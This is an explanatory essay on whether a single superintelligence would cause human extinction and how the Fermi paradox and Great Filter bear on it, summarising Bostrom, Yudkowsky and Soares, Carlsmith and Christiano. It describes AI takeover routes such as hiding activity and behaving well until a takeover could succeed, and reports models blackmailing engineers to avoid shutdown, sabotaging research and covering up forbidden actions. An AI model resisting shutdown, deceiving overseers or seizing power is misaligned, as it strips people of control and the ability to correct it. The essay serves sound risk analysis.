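# Would a single superintelligence lead to human extinction, and what does the Fermi paradox say about it?

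## What exactly is being claimed?

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, from physics to persuasion to military planning. For more than twenty years, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a system could end up in sole control of the world, and that humanity would then die out. A separate argument starts from astronomy. Our galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, many much older than the Sun, and nobody has found a trace of another civilisation near any of them. Some writers take this as a sign that civilisations usually destroy themselves, and a few name superintelligence as the likely cause.

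People often confuse the two ideas, though neither depends on the other. They also use "takeover", "doom" and "extinction" so loosely that two people can agree with the same statement and still expect different outcomes. Defining a few terms clears up much of the confusion.

### One power, one purpose, one mind

A single power in charge of everything is usually called a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its territory, such as who holds land and who pays tax. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, because it would not control them.

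Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. It could also be a self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another until holding out no longer benefits anyone and everyone acts in concert. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, and that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. So a prediction that a singleton will kill everyone is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of singleton and its goals.

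People who imagine a unified superintelligence usually assume that it has unity of control (no rival can overrule it), unity of goals (all its parts work toward the same ends, and continue to do so) and unity of mind (there is one subject of experience). A system could easily have one of these without the others.

Of the three, a democratic world republic has only unity of control. It has one highest authority, but its citizens are billions of separate minds who want different things. Bostrom says explicitly that a singleton "need not be monolithic".

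An ant colony has something close to unity of goals without the rest. The ants feed the same brood and defend the same nest, yet no ant is in charge. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson as saying that no worker's brain holds a blueprint of the social order and that there is no caste of overseers.

A man who wants to give up smoking and also wants a cigarette has only unity of mind. He is one subject of experience, but his two goals conflict and he rules nobody. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) points out that people often change their minds, even about fundamental values, and don't reliably pursue the values they have.

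An AI could combine these in unfamiliar ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for extinction in a 2025 book. They stress that an AI can copy itself almost instantly, with every copy working toward the same goal, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The copies would have unity of goals, but a million of them could still have one mind, a million minds or none, and they would control the world only if they won control of it.

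### Four different endings

"The end of humanity" can mean at least four things. Each row of the table describes how one of them could happen while the thing in the next row survives.

| What ends | How it could end without the next |
|---|---|
| Human control | A machine singleton enforces a few background rules, almost unnoticed. People live ordinary lives, but nobody can overrule it. |
| Human life | All humans die. Other animals live on, or machines that have experiences do. |
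| Consciousness | Every creature that feels anything is gone. Machines that feel nothing go on planning, mining and building. |
| All intelligent activity | The machines stop too. Perhaps bacteria remain. |

Bostrom describes the case in the top row, a superintelligent singleton that could be almost undetectable in the daily lives of those living under it. The third row depends on whether a superintelligence could pursue goals without experiencing anything, which is harder to judge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* that a system can pursue goals without human-like desires or emotions. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays persistently to win, though few people think it wants anything. Nobody knows whether this would also be true of a superintelligence, or whether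 thinking at that level brings experience with it.

A disaster need not go through every row in order. A large enough asteroid could kill all humans without any machine having taken control first. Mice might outlive humans, in which case feeling would continue after planning and toolmaking had stopped.

Writers often conflate these endings. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the premises of Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject and defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilisation, which some humans could survive. AI Frontiers refers to AIs "disempowering or destroying humanity", which covers the top two rows in one phrase. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, uses a still broader notion, in which an existential risk threatens to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. By that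 definition, a machine that killed every human and then settled the galaxy would not have annihilated Earth's intelligent life, because the machine would itself be an example of it. The event would be a catastrophe only if the machine's future were a poor substitute for ours. Human extinction in the strict sense means that all humans die, but whether a scenario qualifies can still depend on whether heavily altered descendants count as survivors.

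### The empty sky

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. According to Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Fermi doubted that anyone could travel between the stars, not that aliens might exist. Michael Hart made a stronger argument in 1975, that if aliens existed they would have colonised the galaxy by now, and since they are not here, they do not exist. In 1980 Frank Tipler argued that self-replicating machines would do the colonising. Gray objects that this is an argument with several unproven premises, not a paradox. It assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would quickly fill the galaxy, including Earth, and that their settlements would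 last for millions of years. Gray is right about the logic, but we still have to explain which of those premises is false or accept that expanding civilisations are extremely rare.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) listed nine stages on the way from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They are a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and expansion into space. If nothing we can see has completed this path, at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Hanson called whatever makes completion so unlikely the Great Filter. An early filter is one that humanity has already passed, perhaps at the origin of life, while a late filter is still ahead. Hanson suspected that most of the difficulty was in biology and therefore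 in the past.

A late filter need not kill anyone. Hanson's final step covers the chance of "not destroying ourselves soon (or permanently banning colonization)", and the words in brackets describe a civilisation that survives but does not colonise space.

Whether any of the four endings would hide a civilisation from distant astronomers depends largely on whether it prevents expansion to other stars. In their review *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) note that the traces of Earth's present technology are hard to detect at astronomical distances and short-lived on astronomical timescales. Expansion would be easier to see because it would visibly rearrange other stars, and it does not require the founders to be alive. Bostrom thinks the most likely colonists are self-replicating probes controlled by AI, which could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of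 million years at a tenth of the speed of light.

A civilisation could therefore lose control to a machine, die out, or even leave behind nothing that can feel, and still be visible if the machine goes on to spread. From a thousand light years away, a galaxy full of probes may look much the same whether their makers are flourishing or long dead. Only the end of all intelligent activity guarantees silence. In the other three cases, the sky stays quiet only if whatever remains also fails to expand or decides not to, and that further assumption needs its own defence.

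### From one superintelligence to human extinction

The direct argument does not use astronomy. The version here follows the structure of Betz's reconstruction and MIRI's statement, and it lists the assumptions about unity as separate steps.

- D1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
- D2. It works persistently toward long-term goals, and when something gets in its way it changes its plans and keeps its goals. *Needs unity of goals.*
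- D3. Those goals give no lasting weight to human survival.
- D4. For almost any such goal it helps to have more resources and fewer rivals (the thesis of "instrumental convergence"), and humans both depend on those resources and could interfere. *Needs unity of goals.*
- D5. The system gains so large an advantage that no human group and no other AI can stop it. *Needs unity of control.*
- D6. It keeps both its power and its goals for long enough to act on D4. *Needs unity of control and of goals.*
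- Conclusion: all humans die.

Unity of mind is not part of the argument. The argument applies equally to a superintelligence with no experiences and one with a rich inner life.

Unity of goals, by contrast, matters a great deal to the argument. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if all things were red cubes, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. That conflict arises between utility maximisers, agents that push one aim as far as it will go. A system with milder or more changeable aims may never fight over the last unit of energy, and for such a system D4 is much weaker.

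The most direct objection is to D5 and D6. A Palladium essay argues that minds and governments always contain division and pull together only against outside resistance, so a would-be singleton would lose both its coherence and its values soon after winning. If this is right, D6 fails, but humans might still not survive. The same essay grants that a future of many competing machine powers may be "incompatible with natural humanity". Several AIs competing for the same land and sunlight could starve everyone just as one could. D5 and D6 are premises of this particular route to extinction, and other routes don't require them.

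### From silence to a common fate

The argument from silence begins with the sky and reaches humanity only at the end.

- F1. If a civilisation or its machines had begun a lasting expansion anywhere within view, long enough ago, we would see the results.
- F2. We see nothing of the kind.
- F3. So almost none of the many places where life could start ever produces an expanding civilisation. There is a Great Filter.
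- F4. A large part of that filter lies after humanity's present stage.
- F5. Civilisations that fail at this later stage fail by dying out.
- F6. Humanity has no special reason to expect better luck than the others.
- Conclusion: humanity will probably die out before it spreads to the stars.

Gray would object to F2 because radio searches have covered only a small part of the spectrum, mostly looking at each position for a few minutes. That is a fair objection about faint signals, but Wilman and colleagues reply that the premise concerns colonisation on a vast scale, which astronomers would have noticed by now without a dedicated search. The threat depends on F4, which silence alone does not establish, because a filter at the origin of life would leave the sky just as empty. F6 comes from Bostrom. If almost all species at our stage go extinct, he sees no reason to think we will be luckier.

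No premise on this list requires a unified agent, and F1 is more likely to hold without one. Hanson expects a society to expand so long as it is competitive enough for many of its members to hold and act on their own views. When Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, rival peoples filled the gap. A unified agent has no rivals, so it could forbid expansion and enforce the ban. That would produce silence without anyone dying, and the argument would fail at F5. But to explain why the whole sky is silent, nearly every civilisation would have to make the same choice.

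The argument as it stands also doesn't involve AI, so it needs the added premise that superintelligence destroys the other civilisations. The astronomer Michael Garrett proposes this in The Conversation, suggesting that superintelligence may arrive just as a species is trying to move beyond a single planet. If the proposed cause is one superintelligence in sole control, the argument also requires D2 to D6 to hold for nearly every civilisation, not only ours.

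The two arguments are logically independent. If life is so rare that Earth is the only inhabited planet in the observable universe, F4 loses its support, but premises D1 to D6 are unaffected. The direct argument fails at D1 if nobody can ever build a superintelligence, but the argument from silence can still be made with nuclear war or an engineered plague as the cause of extinction.

Evidence about one can still bear on the other. Hanson argued that if the filter lies ahead of us and kills, at least one possible disaster must be much more probable than it otherwise looks. Superintelligence would be one candidate, along with nuclear war and ecological collapse, but the silence is not evidence for it over the others.

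## Why might a superintelligence in sole control cause human extinction?

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. When asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares, the president of MIRI, said yes, if anyone builds it soon with anything like modern methods and today's understanding of AI. His answer leaves open the possibility that people who know far more than anyone does now could someday build a safe superintelligence.

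The argument that a superintelligence would cause human extinction depends on what goals it might have, how much power it might gain, and what it would then do to the planet. Most of the public debate is about goals and power, but people who agree on both still disagree about whether anyone would survive.

### Could something so clever have such bad goals?

Intelligence alone might not stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, although people often assume at first that it would be too intelligent to do something so stupid or wicked. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The search for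 a good plan works in the same way whatever the plan is for, so a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the simpler example of a machine programmed to lose at chess. He points out that making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't make it try to win or to fight poverty, even once it has learned what people mean by "good".

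Bostrom thinks a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, even if there are some that would move anyone who fully understood them. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We might well call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, including scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

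The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Bostrom also says that his thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. So orthogonality means we can't assume that intelligence alone would guarantee good goals, but it doesn't establish premise D3, that the system's goals would give no lasting weight to human survival.

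Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction is likely because of how companies make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, but nobody writes in its goals, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans went on to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing their book, objected that the comparison is weak because developers have far more control than natural selection had, since they can, for instance, choose the training examples and test the results in staged situations.

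### Why would it want power?

We might be able to predict some of a superintelligence's intermediate goals even if we knew nothing about its final ones. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed. An AI built to count grains of sand would count fewer if someone reprogrammed it to plant trees, so it has a reason to resist the reprogramming. Bostrom suggests that for software, keeping its goals matters even more than survival, since programs can copy themselves and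 change bodies. A system might let you delete it if a copy with the same goal were running elsewhere.

The third is resources, which matter most for human survival. A machine that calculates pi could use more computers, more electricity to run them and more material to build them. Pi has no last digit, so more of each would always be useful.

Bostrom also lists reasons for an agent to change its own final goals. To gain others' trust, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. It might also change its goals in response to what others want them to be, or because it has a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might drop a goal that takes up more storage than the goal is ever likely to be worth. A singleton would have little need to gain trust, because it could overrule everyone. That makes sole control a little more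 worrying than a world in which AIs have to bargain.

An AI has the strongest reasons to seek power when its goal is open-ended and long-term. A system that has to book a flight by Friday gains nothing from taking over the world, so not every AI would try. Philosophers also dispute whether real agents would be coherent enough to follow those reasons to the end. If an AI did follow them, the result would differ from an ordinary accident because the AI would be working against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

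### Do today's AIs have bad goals?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. These models seem to have resisted the shutdown because it would have kept them from completing their tasks, which would be an example of instrumental convergence.

Anthropic's own researchers came to favour a different explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of the behaviour in Claude, the company's AI, to gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In the tests, the model instead acted on its own with software tools. They think it took the unfamiliar prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and played the AI as AIs usually behave in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved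 more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail reflects science fiction more than any settled desire to survive, though a superintelligence that imitated such stories could still be dangerous.

They then tried to train the behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

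A third kind of training matched that result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though its examples looked much less like the tests. In these examples, a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no special training.

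But the same work also shows that training can fix a model's score on a test while leaving most of the problem in place, so that the test no longer detects it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside AI models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Lindsey also worries that such behaviour will get harder to catch. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is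 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

AI may also help fix alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. But the study covered only failures that public tests can already measure, which would exclude a goal that a system successfully hides.

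None of these experiments tests D3 directly. A model might care a good deal about people and still blackmail someone in 3% of staged dilemmas, or it might never do so because it cares only about passing the test. Training may be able to shape an AI's values, since teaching a model reasons clearly changed what it did in unfamiliar situations. But nobody has shown that such values would last in a system far more capable than its makers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

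### Could one system overrule everyone else?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. Whether a lead is that big depends on how fast the competing projects are improving. If two projects both double their abilities every *d* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader's abilities are 2^(L/d) times the follower's. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if abilities double every year, 64 times if they double every month, and about 67 million times if they double every week.

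This is only an illustration, since "ability" has no agreed unit and a follower might steal or copy the leader's work. But it shows why so much of the debate is about speed. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that their case depends on a sudden leap in AI abilities, an assumption the book does little to defend. If progress is more gradual, Carlsmith expects people to see smaller failures first, such as an AI stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. They could respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements. But he doesn't count on such a response, citing climate change as a case where clear warnings weren't enough.

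Greater intelligence also doesn't automatically give a system power over people. A system trying to take over would have to acquire computers, money, factories and perhaps human helpers, and either hide what it was doing or be strong enough that discovery wouldn't stop it. How much it could gain by hacking would depend on the defences of the time. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to conceal. Carlsmith adds that a system could outperform the best individual humans without outperforming the best organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AIs of their own.

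An AI would have advantages too. Its copies might coordinate far better than any group of people, and it could keep backups of itself. Threats of retaliation might not deter it if its opponents had no clear target to strike back at. It could also gain power peacefully by selling useful services, and behave well for years until a takeover was more likely to succeed.

Carlsmith thinks the danger could arise without a single winner. He notes that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, even though no single human or institution rules the world. The argument about sole control is narrower than his, because it requires one system to beat the other AIs as well as the humans.

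### If it took over, would everyone die?

Yudkowsky's best-known explanation of why an unstoppable AI would kill us is that it neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares makes the argument at more length in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life.

His first reason is energy. He recalls, though he has not checked the figure for years, that burning the living matter on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on the same area for a day. The Sun offers far more energy, but an AI could use both. If it built collectors all around the Sun, Earth would freeze, whether or not the AI had any use for people.

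His second reason is that humanity, having built one superintelligence, might build another that could threaten the first, even if humans alone might not. Soares thinks that taking us apart would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owns from whatever we came up with next.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI roughly a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Simple astronomy supports him, since Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If Soares's figure for the living world is right, burning all of it would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second. An AI that could enclose the Sun could leave a gap for the sunlight we need and lose very little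 energy.

The delay from keeping humans alive might matter more to an AI than the energy it would take. If an AI built factories as fast as it could, the pollution and waste heat could make Earth unliveable, and people would die as a side effect. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet habitable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year, which is a tiny delay for a project that would last billions of years.

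An AI that had already beaten us could also assign several superintelligent guards to every human using only a trivial share of its resources. This answers Soares's second reason well once the AI is secure, but less well while it is still fighting for control. Christiano agrees that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win, or that such an AI might make threats and carry them out.

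A perfectly indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to spare humans, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. The main question is therefore whether it would care about us even slightly. Christiano thinks it well might. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humans would gladly spend much more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Minds tend to have messy preferences, and there are many ways one could end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

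Soares disagrees. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. The rest survive largely because some people like them. The example partly supports both men, since a little affection was enough to save the species but not most of the horses.

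Soares points out that even an AI that cares about "something like humans" might replace us with an improved version, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might still redesign it to remove animal suffering. An AI might also dislike us, or want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. Since keeping us alive takes so few resources, even a slight preference for or against it could decide whether we survive.

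The training experiments matter most here, because training that is too unreliable to keep an AI under human control might still make it care enough about people to let some of them live. We might then lose control of the world without going extinct, which would still be a terrible result.

Trade is a weaker reason to expect humans to survive, because ordinary trade requires them to have something to offer. Soares argues that a capable enough AI could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner. He doesn't rule out stranger possibilities, such as an AI storing scans of human brains in case it meets aliens who would buy them. But the AI would still have killed the living people, so this would count as survival only for someone who thinks a revived copy of a person is that person.

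Neither side claims to be certain. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at closer to 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes the death of a large fraction of humanity as likely if misaligned AIs take over, but literal extinction as unlikely. Christiano's estimate also covers disasters short of extinction, since one could kill seven billion people and leave more than a billion alive.

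Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In a war between equals, a side that delayed by a few days could lose a large share of everything, so neither could risk slowing down to protect the air or the farmland. Soares doesn't expect long wars of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this cause of death largely disappears, and extinction under a single ruler depends much more on the AI not caring about us at all, or on how much killing it did while taking power.

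### How likely is all this?

Carlsmith's report is a well-known attempt to put numbers on an argument like this one. He split it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true. That assumption is what allows us to multiply them:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
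|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
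| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He told readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make the total too low. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true, so they may count the same doubt several times. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each added step lowers the total. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version and again got about 5%. He regarded his figure as a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

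In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. That figure and his earlier one are now out of date, and the passage of time alone changes them. Someone who already accepts the first two steps of his argument can keep his numbers for the other four and get just under 10%.

Carlsmith's final step is about existential catastrophe, which can happen without anyone dying if everyone permanently loses power. To estimate extinction, we have to replace his 95% with the chance that humans die out after losing power. The Redwood notes mention 10% and 90% as examples of how far apart people might be on this. Since the first five steps multiply to 5.4%, those values would put the chance of extinction at about 0.5% or 4.9%. The Redwood notes say that this disagreement probably shouldn't change what people do, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a takeover, but it changes the estimated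 chance of extinction ninefold. Carlsmith's figure also includes futures with many powerful AIs, so only part of it applies to a single system in control.

Surveys of experts also blur the distinction between extinction and permanent disempowerment. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Another version asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions, but the higher median for the narrower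 event suggests that few of them had a precise figure in mind. Both questions count disempowerment as well as extinction, so we can't tell from the answers how many of these researchers expected everyone to die.

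## Would a unified civilisation be more likely to die out, or less?

Suppose a superintelligence takes control and leaves people alive, or a democratic world government forms and treats everyone well. The new order would still have to last for thousands or millions of years. Unity would help in some ways, since no rival powers would be left to fight a world war. But one bad decision could kill everyone, with nobody elsewhere to carry on.

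### A species with one member

In 2014, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested that a unified civilisation might die out even without an enemy. A species with few members in a small habitat is more likely to go extinct than one with many members spread over a wide area, because a single shock can reach every member. If a technological civilisation merges into one planet-wide superorganism, it becomes in effect a species with one member, in a habitat not much bigger than itself. It could die from war, illness (a flaw that copies itself through the whole system), hunger after a risky bet on next year's harvest, or suicide.

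He used "superorganism" to mean a tightly integrated system whose parts serve the whole and can't survive or reproduce outside it. This kind of unity consists of dependence and doesn't require a ruler, shared goals or a shared mind. For example, few Californians could now live as subsistence farmers, although no single authority made them depend on distant farms. Conversely, if a dictator had complete control over a world of self-sufficient villages, the villagers could still easily survive the government's collapse.

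Schwitzgebel's argument depends on three conditions. First, technological civilisations would almost always have to merge in this way, which he found somewhat plausible because specialisation makes people more productive and more dependent on one another. Second, the collapse would have to be close to permanent. He compared future people to cells in a body, such as a liver cell, which can pass on its genes only if the whole person has children. If a government grew sterile people from genetic templates it controlled, a population of billions might have only a few lines of descent. Third, the habitat would have to be small relative to the organism, so that only one or a few superorganisms existed and they died before they could spread to many other stars.

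The first condition must hold in full to explain the Fermi paradox, but humanity would be in danger even if only our own civilisation merged. Schwitzgebel thought his idea was at best a partial solution to the paradox, because if visible civilisations arise easily and often, we shouldn't expect all of them to collapse quickly for this reason.

### What could a single authority prevent?

Some of Schwitzgebel's readers replied that a unified civilisation could plan for these dangers. If coordination is easy, it could store food, preserve genetic diversity and build in safeguards against suicide. One reader added that a disease would be unlikely to wipe out colonies on several planets, since germs don't drift between planets and there would be time to stop the ships that might carry them. Schwitzgebel answered that a self-copying flaw might travel by radio, as a computer virus could.

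Bostrom makes a broader case for a singleton. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. It could also stop a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared, and prevent one state or small group from using a sudden technological lead to harm everyone else. If evolution were leading to a terrible outcome, a singleton could change which traits help people or machines to reproduce.

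The race to build powerful AI is a present-day example. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries leads developers to take risks that could harm everyone, including the winner. They compare this with the Cuban Missile Crisis and conclude that global coordination is the only solution. Coordination wouldn't necessarily require a world government, since countries could agree on AI and still disagree about other things.

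How much a single authority could help depends partly on how many people would otherwise be able to end civilisation. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers a world in which *N* people, such as molecular biologists with the right knowledge, could each do it independently. If each has a probability *P* of doing so in a given year, civilisation's median lifespan is roughly

ln 2 / (*N* × *P*) years.

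With *P* at one in a million, which the paper calls probably too low, 3,000 such people give civilisation a median lifespan of about 231 years, compared with about 693,000 years for one such person. Adding an equally dangerous superintelligence to the 3,000 would shorten the median by only about four weeks. The paper therefore treats the superintelligence as unimportant, but this assumes that it would be no more dangerous than a biologist, which is disputed. By the same formula, a singleton that took the dangerous ability away from all 3,000 would reduce the total risk as long as its own chance of ending civilisation stayed below 0.3% a year.

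Schwitzgebel accepted that a tightly connected society would have strong reasons to avoid risks, but argued that nothing would make it good at judging them. Banana growers know that planting one variety everywhere invites disease, yet it is still to their short-term advantage to do it. When many societies compete, those that judge badly fail and the others remain. A single society has to judge well from the start, because there would be no others left after a fatal mistake.

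Bostrom recognises the same weakness: "All the eggs are in one basket." If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake it, its citizens may emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run societies. A bad singleton would have no such neighbours. Writing at Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments last only if they raise loyal successors, but while free countries exist, they have to expose those successors to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind. A world government would remove that pressure. A machine ruler that never aged might not need a successor.

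### Shared risks and independent ones

The invented numbers below show what separation can and can't do. Imagine ten settlements that share nothing, each with a 1% chance of dying in any century. The chance that all ten die in the same century is

0.01^10 = 10^-20.

At that rate, you would expect the civilisation to last far longer than the present age of the universe. But suppose the settlements also share one risk, such as a war between them or a flaw in software they all use, with a 0.1% chance per century of killing everyone. That chance is 10^17 times the earlier rate, so adding an eleventh settlement would make practically no difference, while halving the shared risk would almost double the civilisation's expected lifespan.

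Independence also protects the settlements less than the tiny number suggests if survivors never resettle the places that have died, because the settlements can die one by one. The last of the ten would then die after about 29,000 years on average, only about three times as long as a single settlement would last. Almost all of the protection comes from resettlement.

Even a small shared risk adds up. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so at a constant 0.1% per century the chance of surviving that long is

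0.999^10,000 ≈ e^-10 ≈ 0.005%.

The risk per century is called the hazard rate. The table compares three constant rates with one that falls.

| Hazard rate per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | about 2 in 10^44 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 37% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every 10,000 years | 93% | 87% |

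The civilisation in the last row starts with the same risk as the one in the second row, yet it will probably still exist after a million years. In fact, it has about an 87% chance of surviving for ever, as far as these risks are concerned, because all its future hazards add up to only about 0.145. The general formula is

chance of surviving to time *T* = e^-(the sum of the hazard up to *T*).

If the hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, that sum grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. The same is true even if the hazard keeps falling, but only in proportion to one divided by the time elapsed, although the sum then grows very slowly.

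A summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains why it matters whether we measure risk per century or over the whole future. To raise a civilisation's chance of surviving to some distant date by one percentage point, we have to make that chance at least 1%. If the date is a billion years away, the average risk of extinction must be below about one in two million per century. Promising to reduce humanity's total risk by "just" 1% can therefore mean assuming that every future century will be extremely safe.

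According to *Duration of the time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that the hazard rate will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Rich societies could protect themselves against natural disasters, and cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the winter that followed. Cheap local production would keep supply chains short enough to regrow after a disruption, which is almost the opposite of the growing dependence that worries Schwitzgebel.

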